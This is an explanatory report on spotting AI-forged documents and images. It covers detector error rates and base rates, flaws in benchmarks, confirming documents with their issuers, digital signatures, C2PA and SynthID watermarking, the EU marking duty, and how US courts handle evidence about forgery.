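| Who sent the bank-details email | Result of the domain checks |
|---|---|
| The supplier | Pass |
| A fraudster who typed the supplier's address into the sender field | Fail, if the supplier has set up the checks |
| A fraudster who registered a domain that looks like the supplier's | Pass, for the fraudster's domain |
| A fraudster who logged in to the supplier's mailbox | Pass, for the supplier's domain |

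A valid DKIM signature from the supplier's real domain is strong evidence that a system with the supplier's key sent the message and that the signed text has not changed since. A failed check is weaker evidence of forgery, because forwarding can cause a failure and some small firms set up the checks badly. The examiner needs the original message file, since a screenshot or printout leaves out most of the headers.

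Some software also checks what an email claims. *PiMRef* (2025) describes a system that compares the claims with known facts, on the reasoning that a fluent AI-written email can still make false claims. For example, a message might claim to be from the supplier but come from a domain the supplier has never owned.

A fraudster who has taken over a supplier's mailbox can send emails from the right domain with a valid digital signature. He can also read years of emails from the supplier's bookkeeper and copy her phrasing, or reply within an existing conversation. The supplier or its email provider holds the evidence of the break-in, which is in the account's login records and any rules he added to hide replies. The customer can't see these, so the quickest way for the customer's clerk to find out is to call the supplier on a number already on file.

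## What does a detector's alarm prove in everyday use?

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, each with one document, and 100 of the documents are forged. Its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the forged documents and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only about 15% of the documents it flags are forged. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 10 genuine documents, and about 90% of the documents it flagged would be forged.

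The false positive rate matters because it applies to nearly every document that arrives. Ronfleux-Corail, Bernard and colleagues (2026) report in *DocQT* that MAIF, a French insurer that employs two of them, receives more than 100,000 documents a month for claims. If nearly all are genuine, a 5% false positive rate would produce almost 5,000 false alarms a month. Clearing them at ten minutes each would take about 800 hours.

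A single accuracy figure doesn't show this problem. The detector in the example classifies 95% of the documents correctly, but a program that approved every document would classify 99% correctly.

### Adding an alarm to other evidence

The same calculation is easier with odds. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. Here that is 90% divided by 5%, or 18, so an alarm is 18 times as likely on a forged document as on a genuine one.

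odds of forgery after an alarm = odds before × likelihood ratio

Before the alarm, the odds are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. Multiplying by 18 gives 18 to 99, which is again about 15%. The result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Share of documents that are forged | Alarms that are right, at a 5% false positive rate | Alarms that are right, at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 47% |
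| 1% | 15% | 90% |
| 5% | 49% | 98% |
| 20% | 82% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |

Researchers often test detectors on an even mix of genuine and forged documents, as in the bottom row, which makes alarms look far more reliable than they would be at an insurer.

Other evidence changes the starting odds. Suppose the account number on an invoice differs from the supplier's earlier one, which happens with 40% of forged invoices and 2% of genuine ones. The mismatch has a likelihood ratio of 20, so it raises the odds of forgery from 1:99 to 20:99. If the detector also raises an alarm, the odds become 360:99, a probability of 78%.

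Multiplying like this is correct only if the two warnings are independent, both among genuine documents and among forged ones. A blurred photograph could make software misread the account number and also set off the detector. The insurer would then be counting one blur as two pieces of evidence.

A score just above the threshold also deserves less weight than a very high one. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports that a system combining five detectors misjudged 106 of 2,000 images. The score was within 0.1 of the threshold in 32 of those errors and close to either end of the scale in only 7.

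Even a correct alarm may not mean the document is forged. Ronfleux-Corail and colleagues point out that customers highlight lines, add notes and apply watermarks to genuine documents. A detector of altered pixels may rightly flag these changes, but to an insurer looking for fraud, those flags are false alarms.

### Thresholds that fail on documents

The likelihood ratio is only as accurate as the two rates behind it, and both depend on the threshold. Zhao and colleagues, whose corresponding author works for the detector company Scam.ai, tested 14 detectors on eight document collections. Their results show that the standard threshold of 0.5 can work badly for documents. The strongest detector, CAFTB-Net, had an average AUC of 0.89, so it usually scored altered pixels above genuine ones. F1 combines the share of altered pixels that a detector marks with the share of marked pixels that are in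 fact altered. At the 0.5 threshold, CAFTB-Net's average F1 was only 0.49, and the other 13 detectors averaged between 0.03 and 0.36.

The abstract describes the AUCs as at least 0.76, which is too generous because four of the 14 detectors averaged less than 0.65. Several others ranked pixels well but still had a poor F1.

Part of the explanation is a low base rate, since forgers alter so little of each page. If 1% of the pixels are altered and a detector marks 10% of the page, at least nine in ten of its marks are wrong. Zhao and colleagues also argue that scores on documents tend to fall below 0.5, so detectors mark too little. A detector that marks too much needs a higher threshold and one that marks too little needs a lower one, so an institution has to test the detector on its own documents to learn which applies.

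The abstract also overstates what resetting the threshold on ten local images achieved. It reports closing 39% to 55% of the gap between a detector's original F1 and its F1 with the best threshold for each image. The 55% came from using 200 images, which raised one detector's F1 from 0.104 to 0.319. Ten images raised it to 0.255, closing about 38% of the gap. That is still a good improvement from so few images, but the researchers had mostly chosen cases where a reset looked likely to help, and it made the results worse in two control cases.

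Choosing a better threshold does not make every detector accurate. On receipts that people had altered with ordinary image editors, none of the 14 detectors exceeded an F1 of 0.32, even with the best threshold for each image.

An insurer could not use these results to calculate what share of its alarms would be correct. The F1 scores leave out genuine documents, which made up 183 of the 218 receipts in that collection's test set, so they don't measure how often a detector flags a genuine document. All eight collections also predate current AI editing tools.

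### The effect of ordinary compression

Many detectors look for JPEG traces, which depend on the table that sets how coarsely the software rounds each image. Cameras, scanners and apps use different tables. Ronfleux-Corail and colleagues found 859 different tables in 13,455 real documents from MAIF, whereas DocTamper, the standard research collection, has one.

FFDN, a detector that reads an image's compression table along with the picture, had an F1 of 0.927 on DocTamper's forged images. Recompressing the same images with tables from MAIF's documents lowered its F1 to 0.708, and training it with those tables raised the score to 0.853. Because the forgeries were the same throughout, this is good evidence that a mismatch in compression harms this kind of detector. Mesorch, which does not read the table, scored 0.70 on the recompressed images whether or not it was trained with MAIF's tables.

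Training with MAIF's tables also reduced FFDN's false marks on genuine MAIF documents. On untouched files, these fell from 5.6 to 1.5 per 10,000 pixels, roughly a fourfold reduction. The researchers report a nearly tenfold reduction, but they compare results on untouched files with results on recompressed ones.

The lowest false-alarm rate measured on MAIF's documents was 0.87 per 10,000 pixels, or about 750 wrongly marked pixels on an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch. That average could come from a speck on every page or a large patch on a few. An insurer would need to know which, because that affects how many customers it wrongly suspects.

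Compression does not explain all the failures. F1 reached 0.900 on T-SROIE, a collection of altered receipts, but no more than 0.259 on Find-it Again, another receipt collection, although the detectors had trained on both. T-SROIE has a single compression table, like DocTamper, while Find-it Again uses a lossless format. No version scored above 0.074 on a collection that professional editors had altered by hand and the researchers had excluded from training. A detector that scores 0.900 on one set of receipts could therefore still be nearly useless to an insurer.

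### Giveaways in the test images

A detector can also do well on a test without learning to recognize signs of generation. Researchers often collect genuine images from one source and make the fakes another way, so the two groups may differ in size, shape, subject or file format, and a detector can learn those differences instead. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) lists these and other shortcuts. In the GPT-4o receipts, every fake was a PNG and every real one a JPEG, so a detector could have told them apart by file format alone.

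In GenImage, a widely used image collection, heavy JPEG compression seemed to improve one detector, although compression destroys the traces such detectors use. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) traces part of the effect to differences in file format. After the researchers saved every image at the same quality, the apparent gain in AUC fell from 0.022 to 0.011, and nearly all of the remaining gain came from images made by one older generator.

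A detector that had learned to associate PNG files with fakes might flag customers' screenshots, which many phones save as PNGs, and pass an AI-generated receipt saved as a JPEG. The best protection is to make each test forgery from a genuine document and process both in the same way. Wu and colleagues, one of whom works for Scam.ai, came close to this by pasting only the altered field back into the original image, so a detector had little except the edit to rely on.

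### Mistakes that nobody counts

Researchers running a trial know which documents are forged, but the insurer in the example knows this only for the documents it investigates. If it checks all 585 flagged documents, it will find the 90 forgeries among them and learn that 15% of its alarms are right. It will not find the 10 forgeries that the detector missed, so it cannot work out the detection rate.

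This gap is dangerous because forgers adapt. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a February 2026 test by Succinct Labs, a company that works on cryptographic proofs, simple processing of AI-made images cut the detection rates of the three best commercial detectors from at least 90% to between 11% and 36%. Using a generator that the detector was not trained on can have a similar effect.

If the insurer's detection rate fell to 36%, the detector would flag 36 forgeries and the same 495 genuine documents. Total alarms would drop by only 9%, but the insurer would confirm 60% fewer forgeries, so a manager could easily conclude that fraud had declined.

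The insurer can guard against this by checking a random sample of unflagged documents with their issuers. The sample would need to be large. Before the decline, only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged documents were forged, so a sample of 500 would more likely than not contain none.

The count of confirmed forgeries may be wrong too. A customer who abandons a £40 claim when asked for proof may have forged the receipt or simply decided that £40 was not worth the argument. An insurer that records every abandoned claim as fraud will overestimate how often its alarms are right. If the vendor then trains the detector on those records, the detector will learn to repeat its mistakes.

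### Does a second detector help?

If two detectors each have a likelihood ratio of 18 and their errors are independent, alarms from both have a combined ratio of 324. A document that sets off both is then 77% likely to be a forgery, assuming a base rate of 1%. If the second detector always gives the same answer as the first, the probability stays at 15%, as it is with one alarm.

Real detectors fall in between, and their errors often overlap. In *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), at least 18 of 24 detector configurations missed the same 222 of 600 AI-made images. Flagging an image when any detector raised an alarm caught some of these but also produced more false alarms.

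The overlap arises partly because different detectors can depend on the same evidence. Three of the five detectors in *Fusion Under Component Failure* use fine traces that compression removes, and the images the system misclassified were more heavily compressed than the rest. A receipt photograph compressed by a messaging app could therefore cause errors in all three at once.

Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms, but it can also miss most AI-made images. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that, on 400 images, the false positive rate was 28% when one alarm was enough, 2% when two detectors had to agree and zero when three did. The two most dissimilar detectors never agreed on a false alarm, but they also agreed on only 15 of the 200 AI-made images, because one of them caught only 19 by itself. With no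 joint false alarms on 200 genuine images, the true rate of joint false alarms could still be as high as 1.5%. The likelihood ratio of their joint alarm could then be as low as 5, which makes it weaker evidence than an alarm from the single detector in the example.

An institution that uses two detectors should therefore measure how often both flag the same document. If both flag the same 80% of forged documents and the same 1% of genuine ones, their joint alarm has a likelihood ratio of 80. At a base rate of 1%, about 45% of the documents flagged by both are forged.

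### Who measured the detector?

Buyers mostly see figures from vendors, who choose the test images, the threshold and which result to advertise. Outsiders seldom check these claims. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, cite an earlier comparison, Deepfake-Eval-2024, in which detectors, including commercial ones, were markedly less accurate on images circulating online than marketing claims suggested. A vendor's figure is reasonable evidence that its product works on images like those in its own test, but weak evidence about anything else. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, also question whether the high accuracy that researchers often report for their own detectors holds up in real use.

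Much of the evidence on documents comes from one company, Scam.ai. At least seven studies of AI forgeries and detectors have links to it, including the tests of receipts and loan reviewers. Simiao Ren of Scam.ai is the corresponding author of the benchmarks by Wu and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, and of *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (2026), a comparison of free detectors by Ren, Zhou and colleagues. These papers share methods and cite one another, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

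Scam.ai benefits if existing tools look inadequate, but none of the three benchmarks tests one of its products, so they do not show that it would do better. The results also depend on the quality of the forgeries. Wu and colleagues tried seven image-editing systems, used the two that drew text well enough, and checked every image by eye. Their results describe good forgeries, and clumsier ones should be easier to catch.

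Still, there are reasons to take the work seriously. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the DocTamper detector's published F1 of 0.914 exactly before testing it on other collections. Research groups without links to the company have also found that off-the-shelf detectors do poorly on documents, so that general finding is more reliable than any particular percentage.

Independent comparisons of commercial products are scarce and small. Deshmukh and colleagues tested five commercial services and 31 other models on the same 100 images, of which 79 were fake and 21 real. The fakes were mostly things like face swaps, AI avatars and stills from generated videos, and none of the categories was documents. Succinct Labs tested seven commercial services on 1,563 real images and five AI versions of each. These included 183 real receipts on which image models had been told to double every price. Three services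 appear in both tests:

| Service | Mixed fakes caught (July 2026) | Real images flagged | AUC | AI-edited receipts caught (February 2026) | Real receipts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 83.5% | 9.5% | 0.89 | 3.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| TruthScan | 35.4% | 0% | 0.92 | 99.8% | 4.4% | 1.00 |
| Sightengine | 25.3% | 0% | 0.70 | 16.1% | 1.6% | 0.70 |

A buyer who saw only the first test would probably choose Reality Defender, and one who saw only the second would choose TruthScan. The tests used different images and were run several months apart, and the vendors may have updated their products in between. TruthScan had a higher AUC than Reality Defender in the first test. It ranked the images well, but its threshold was too high for them.

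The first test included only 21 real images, too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Reality Defender flagged two of them, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 30%. Deshmukh and colleagues nevertheless suggest that an organisation could plausibly trust Reality Defender and the top-ranked Neural Defend without human review. Reality Defender was right in 97% of its alarms, but only because four-fifths of the images were fake. If 1% of images were fake, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make about 8% of its alarms right, and 6% or 7% of Neural Defend's.

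Succinct Labs has an interest in detectors failing, since it argues for cryptographic provenance as the alternative. Its finding that TruthScan succeeded on receipts is more believable for that reason, and it published its images and code. But doubling every price changes a receipt in many places, and some image models redraw the whole picture when they edit it, so the result may not carry over to a receipt with one repainted digit.

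Even with TruthScan's 99.8%, an insurer would have a lot of checking to do. With a false positive rate of 4.4%, fewer than one in five alarms would be right if 1% of receipts were forged. TruthScan's AUC, which rounds to 1.00, suggests a higher threshold would remove most of the false alarms. Showing that the detector's false positive rate was as low as 0.1% would take far more than 183 genuine receipts.

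## When is it better to confirm a document with its source?

An insurer with 585 flagged documents can settle most of them without further examination by asking the plumber, clinic or shop named on each one. It could also skip the detector and ask about every document it receives, and the choice between the two depends mostly on cost.

Asking the source is worthwhile when the chance of forgery multiplied by the loss avoided exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose a call takes ten minutes of a clerk's time, which costs about £5. The table uses the insurer's earlier figures of 10,000 documents, 100 of them forged, and a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate.

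| Documents | Share forged | Claim above which a £5 call pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| All, with no detector | 1% | £500 |
| Flagged | 15% | £33 |
| Not flagged | 0.1% | £4,700 |
| Not flagged, after the detection rate falls to 36% | 0.7% | £740 |

On these figures, a detector is most useful for deciding which small claims are worth a call, because large claims are worth one whatever the detector finds. The insurer needs an up-to-date detection rate because, as the last row shows, relying on an old one could mean skipping thousands of calls that were worth making.

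### What a confirmation proves

| Route | What a match shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Call to a number already on file | The issuer stands by the document | Whether the issuer is honest |
| Bank or payroll data sent by the issuer | The account holder, balances and payments | Why somebody made a payment |
| Card record | A payment of that amount to that merchant | What the customer bought |
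| Digitally signed PDF | The issuer's key signed this exact file | Whether the contents are true |
| Invoice sent through an official network | A registered supplier's account sent these figures | Whether the supplier did the work |
| Identity chip or wallet | The state issued these details | Whether the person presenting them is the holder |

A call proves little if the clerk takes the phone number from the document, because a forger controls everything printed there. The clerk should also ask the plumber for the total and the account number instead of reading them out, since a busy person may agree to anything that sounds familiar.

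In the UK and the EU, customers can authorise a lender to fetch their transactions directly from their bank, so the lender does not need a document from them. This check would probably have exposed the altered statements in the loan study by Ren and colleagues, who work for the detector company Scam.ai. The AI agents in that study had put fictitious applicants' names on one person's real records, but they could not have changed the bank's own copy.

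Matching receipts to card payments distinguishes the kinds of fake receipt in the Emburse survey. An invented purchase has no matching payment, and an inflated one has a payment for a different amount. A recreated copy of a lost receipt matches because the purchase was real. The method fails for cash and for personal cards whose records the employer cannot see. Card records also show only the total, so a restaurant bill that includes a friend's dinner passes.

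A structured electronic invoice is a data file that accounting software reads directly, so nobody has to judge fonts or pixels. Italy has required most invoices between businesses to pass through its tax agency's exchange since 2019, and many European public bodies use a network called Peppol, where registered providers deliver the files. Even with these systems, a supplier can bill for sixteen hours' work instead of six, and a criminal who takes over the supplier's account can send an invoice that passes every check.

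### How a digital signature works

A picture of a handwritten signature pasted into a PDF is easy to copy. A digital signature is a number that software calculates from the file and a secret key. RSA, one common method, works as follows, with numbers far smaller than real ones:

1. The bank's software turns the statement into a number of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a different one. Here the hash is 4.
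2. The bank has a secret key, 7, and publishes two other numbers, 3 and 33. Its software raises the hash to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That remainder is the signature, and it travels inside the file.
3. The lender's software raises 16 to the power of the public key, 3, which gives 4,096. Dividing by 33 leaves 4.
4. The software hashes the file it received. If the result is also 4, the signature is valid.

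If an applicant changes the balance and the hash becomes 9, the old signature no longer matches. The altered file would need the signature 15, and computing it requires the secret key. Anyone could guess a key as small as 7, but in real RSA the number in place of 33 has more than 600 digits.

The lender also has to know whose public key it is using. A certificate signed by a trusted third party ties the key to the bank's name. A forger can get a certificate in another name and sign with it, so the lender has to check that the name is the bank's as well as that the signature is valid. The same applies to domain signatures on emails.

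A valid signature shows where a file came from and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but not that the contents are true. Payroll software signs an invented salary in the same way as a real one. A screenshot or printout does not keep the signature, so the lender needs the original file.

Passport chips and digital identity wallets use the same mathematics. A criminal could copy a passport's signed data onto another chip, so many chips also hold a secret key that never leaves them. The passport reader sends a random number, and only a chip with the right key can sign it. Wallets do something similar with a key on the holder's phone, and they can share only a single detail, such as the holder's age. EU law requires member states to offer a wallet by the end of 2026. Chips and wallets both avoid the weaknesses of remote checks on photographs, but the service still needs a PIN or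 a face check to link the details to the person.

### Content Credentials

C2PA, an industry coalition that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, wrote a standard for signing images and other media. A camera, editing program or AI generator that follows the standard attaches a signed record, called a Content Credential, of how it made or changed the file. Leica sold the first consumer camera with the feature in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

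A credential can settle a case when it names an AI generator. If an image of a restaurant's paper receipt carries OpenAI's signature, it is not a photograph. A camera's signature is much weaker evidence about the document, because someone can take a genuine photograph of a forged invoice. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes more generally that a valid signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

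Credentials are also optional and easy to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them. Few receipts and payslips carry credentials, and *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that an authenticator could treat a missing one as suspicious only if honest people's files carried them too.

The standard also has security problems. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for the US National Security Agency, examined the specifications and several checking tools. They found that someone could replace a signature's timestamp without detection, and could change the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro while a checking tool still accepted it. A photographer had earlier got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon withdrew the camera's certificate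 in November 2025, but months later one tool still showed the signature as valid and another showed it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been withdrawn.

An official image from Arizona's C2PA pilot programme passed a check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. That is a problem for records that a lender may need years later. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for financial disclosures or legal evidence. They think the coalition can fix the problems, and version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions. Until the coalition fixes the remaining problems, an insurer should treat a credential as a good lead and keep its own dated record of the check.

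### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is part of the image, so removing the metadata does not remove it. Google's SynthID changes an image's pixels in a pattern that people cannot see but matching software can find. OpenAI adopted it in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. This matters for documents because forgeries made with OpenAI's image models are among the hardest to detect.

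Ordinary handling seems to leave the mark in place fairly often. The software found it in the deepfake from The Next Web's headline, a picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell, after people had screenshotted the picture and passed it between platforms. DeepMind's researchers reported in October 2025 that a version of SynthID for partners detected 99.72% of marked images after the worst of the alterations they tried, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The next best method detected 83.37%. At SynthID's rates, an alarm is almost 1,000 times as likely on a marked image as on an unmarked one. But these are Google's own tests, and an insurer would want the same figures for receipts that have gone through a messaging app and the insurer's upload page.

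Google opened its SynthID checker to the public in October 2026. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it recognises marks from only four companies, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Google accepts that heavy editing can weaken the mark and that the checker can, very rarely, find a mark that isn't there. Its terms also prohibit automated bulk checks, so an insurer could use it on one disputed receipt but not on 100,000 documents a month.

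Journalists have found more errors than those figures would suggest:

- In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Google's chatbot Gemini several times about an image the White House had posted. The first answer was that Google's AI tools had altered it, and the third was that they had not made it.
- Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, described Gemini giving contradictory SynthID results for the same video.
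- Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found in October that Google's detector classed five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, which the people who posted them denied. Google then updated the detector.

In the first two cases, the fault may lie in how the chatbot reported the results rather than in the watermark test itself. None of the three cases gives an error rate, because nobody counted the correct answers. They are still reason enough not to use a chatbot's answer as grounds for rejecting a claim.

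Even a correct result can mislead. Google Photos marks pictures edited with one of its AI tools, so a customer who uses AI to tidy the background of a receipt photograph may end up with a marked picture of a genuine receipt. A forged document can also lack a detectable mark when the change is small. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) warns that some edits may be too small to label and detect, such as recolouring a small flower. Changing one digit on an invoice is probably also too small to detect, unless the software redraws the whole page.

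### How many generators mark their images

The best count of how many image generators mark their output is from early 2025. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) reports a test of 50 popular generators, with at least two images from each. Only 19 (38%) applied a machine-readable mark. Twelve used metadata, which is easy to remove, and eight used an invisible watermark; Google's Gemini used both.

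The figure understates coverage in one way, because it gives an obscure app the same weight as ChatGPT. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their images, while most apps built on other companies' models did not. Coverage has grown since OpenAI adopted SynthID. Coverage will not become complete, because people can run open models on their own computers without adding a mark, as Tan and colleagues point out, and further processing can remove existing marks.

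A missing mark is therefore very weak evidence that a document is genuine. Suppose half of all forged documents come from generators that mark their output, and 90% of those marks survive. If 100 of 10,000 documents are forged, 45 of the forgeries carry a mark and 55 don't. If no genuine document carries one, finding no mark lowers the chance that a document is forged only from 1% to about 0.6%. The chance falls even less once forgers learn which generators to avoid.

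### The EU's marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required machine-readable marks on AI-made audio, images, video and text since 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market before then had a grace period until 2 December, which has now ended (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply (European Commission, 2026, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*). Google has signed it.

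It is too early to measure the effect, and the law has gaps that matter for forged documents. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, it exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user put in. Changing £900 to £1,900 on an invoice adds one digit but more than doubles the amount, so the makers of editing apps and the regulators may disagree about whether the exemption applies. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* interprets the Act as covering apps and websites, including free and open-source ones, but not the underlying models that people download. Marks will catch careless forgers more often than they did a year ago, but careful forgers can still find plenty of tools that don't mark their output.

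### What confirmation costs, and who it leaves out

The source can't always confirm a document. Most small traders don't digitally sign their PDFs, and a corner shop may be unable to find one cash sale among thousands. Employers close, schools merge and clinics lose records. An unanswered call should therefore count as "no result", not as a sign of forgery. An issuer can also wrongly deny a genuine document, for instance because an applicant has changed her surname since she left the job. Insurers should count how often issuers take back a denial, just as they count a detector's false alarms.

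Confirmation can also expose private information. A lender that calls an employer reveals that the employee wants a loan, and a bank feed used to confirm a salary may also show medical bills and union fees. Lenders can reduce the harm by asking for permission and collecting only what they need for the decision. They also have to provide another option for people without a smartphone, a digital wallet or a passport with a chip. If paper documents are an easier way to cheat, forgers will use them too, so a lender that accepts them should spend more of its examiners' time on them.

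None of the methods in the table works if the issuer is dishonest. A payroll manager can add a friend to the payroll system and confirm the job by telephone, and the friend's payslip will carry a valid signature. As with a shell company's invoice, there is no forgery for an examiner to find, so the lender would need outside evidence, such as tax records or a visit to the workplace.

### When examination is still needed

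Some documents have nobody left to confirm them. A historian with a letter from 1890, or a family with a dead relative's will, has to rely on the paper, ink and handwriting, and on other records from the period. Forged diaries of Adolf Hitler fooled a German magazine in 1983 until laboratory tests found materials in them that were not used until after the war.

In other cases the issuer is the wrong party to ask. An asylum seeker may hold an arrest warrant from the government he fled. Asking that government could endanger him or his family, and the government has reason to lie. A former employer that denies promising a bonus in writing also has an interest in the answer. An examiner can look at the ink and indentations of a paper letter, or at the structure and history of a PDF. If the employer had signed the file digitally, it could hardly deny the letter without claiming that someone else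 had used its key.

Disputes over a document often begin years after it was accepted, when the people who could have confirmed it have left and its digital certificates have expired. An institution that confirms a document should keep the original file, the name of the person who confirmed it and the exact question asked. If it keeps only a scan, an examiner will have little to examine.

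## What do courts require of evidence about AI forgery?

If an insurer rejects a repair invoice as a forgery and the customer sues in an American court, the judge may have to decide whether the jury can see the invoice and, separately, whether anyone may tell the jury that it is fake. The standard for showing the jury the invoice is low. An expert must meet a higher standard to call it a forgery, and the law is unsettled on testimony from a clerk who simply reports a detector's score.

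### Getting a document before the jury

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern trials in federal courts, and most states have similar rules. Rule 901 requires the side offering a document to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what that side claims. The judge doesn't have to be convinced that the document is genuine. The customer's testimony that the plumber handed her the invoice will usually be enough. The insurer may still argue that the invoice is a forgery, but the jury decides. Rule 902 exempts some items, such as sealed public records and newspapers, from Rule 901's requirement.

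This arrangement assumes that jurors can judge authenticity. Three scholars at Florida State University dispute that in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). An experiment by Tan and colleagues supports them on receipts, since members of the public called about half of the genuine ones fake. But the low standard keeps litigation affordable. If every invoice needed an expert to vouch for it, many small claims would cost more to prove than they were worth.

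### Telling the jury that it is fake

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. The court suggested five factors, which judges apply flexibly. Document detectors do unevenly on them:

| *Daubert* factor | Position for document detectors |
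|---|---|
| Testing | Researchers have tested many on receipts, forms and identity cards, but few on native PDFs |
| Known error rate | It changes with the generator, the compression and the threshold |
| Standards for using the method | NIST and the FIDO Alliance have set or drafted limits for identity documents, but there is little comparable for payslips or invoices |
| Peer review | Outsiders have examined few commercial products |
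| General acceptance | Specialists disagree |

Under Rule 702, any expert's testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. The last two requirements resemble PCAST's foundational validity and validity as applied, although PCAST was stricter about what counts as proof. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has also stated that the side calling the expert must show that each requirement is more likely than not met. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the advisory committee that proposes changes to the rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had been leaving these questions to juries.

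Jurors can check some signs of forgery with little expert support, such as the real account holder's name left in a PDF's bookmarks, but they can't check a detector's score themselves.

An article from *The Legal Intelligencer*, reprinted in the May 2026 meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, similarly complains that detectors may rate a video "86%" likely to be fake without accounting for whether compression caused the result. The article favors analyzing metadata and file structure, which it describes as well established and easier to reproduce. It is right about the scores, but a long-used method can still lack an error rate. For example, the PDF-checking program by Millet and colleagues rated a genuine letter as a moderate risk.

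### A score without an expert

If an expert relies on a detector to reach her opinion, Rule 702 applies to the detector too. The rule does not clearly apply if the insurer's clerk uploads the invoice, prints the score and hands the printout to the jury. Furman gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system without knowing how it works.

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's four requirements to the machine's output. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the committee redrafted the rule in May 2026 but did not publish it for comment again. The new draft replaces the term "machine-generated", which most commenters thought too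 broad, with "artificial intelligence". It would require advance notice and ordinarily an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could replace the expert's explanation, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether the training data suits the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether the other side can find out how it works. A detector tested only on photographs of receipts would do badly on these criteria if the insurer used it on an exported PDF.

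Opponents think the rule is unnecessary:

- The American Bar Association called it redundant because the existing expert rules already handle sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).
- A witness whose testimony U.S. Courts (2026) published had searched the case law in January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative AI model's conclusions without an expert.
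- Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert.

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered the last objection by saying that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Nicole Owens, who heads the federal defender service in Idaho, replied to the point about missing cases that trial judges often settle these disputes without a written opinion, so a search of published rulings will not find them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association agreed that the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases.

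Nobody has counted the unwritten rulings, so neither side can show how common the problem is. The gap in the rules is hard to dispute, since even the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who thinks American rules mostly cope with AI, including AI forgeries, notes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. His article, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), looks for a solution in the hearsay rule, which generally bars statements made outside court. Furman's committee doubts that the rule applies, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a machine. Rule 707 would be useful for forged documents, because detectors are cheap and their scores look objective to people who don't know the false positive rate.

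### What courts have done so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a ruling on whether a document detector's score is admissible, or on an AI-forged payslip, invoice or bank statement. In a related Washington State case, *Puloka*, the court excluded video that AI software had enhanced, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025).

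The best-known case of AI-made evidence is *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute from 2025. The plaintiffs submitted videos of a witness that Judge Victoria Kolakowski found to be AI-generated. She compared them with a genuine video of the same person and noticed robotic speech and mouth movements that did not match the words. One video's metadata listed an iPhone 6, although the plaintiffs' account of how it was made would have required a much newer model. She dismissed the whole lawsuit as a sanction.

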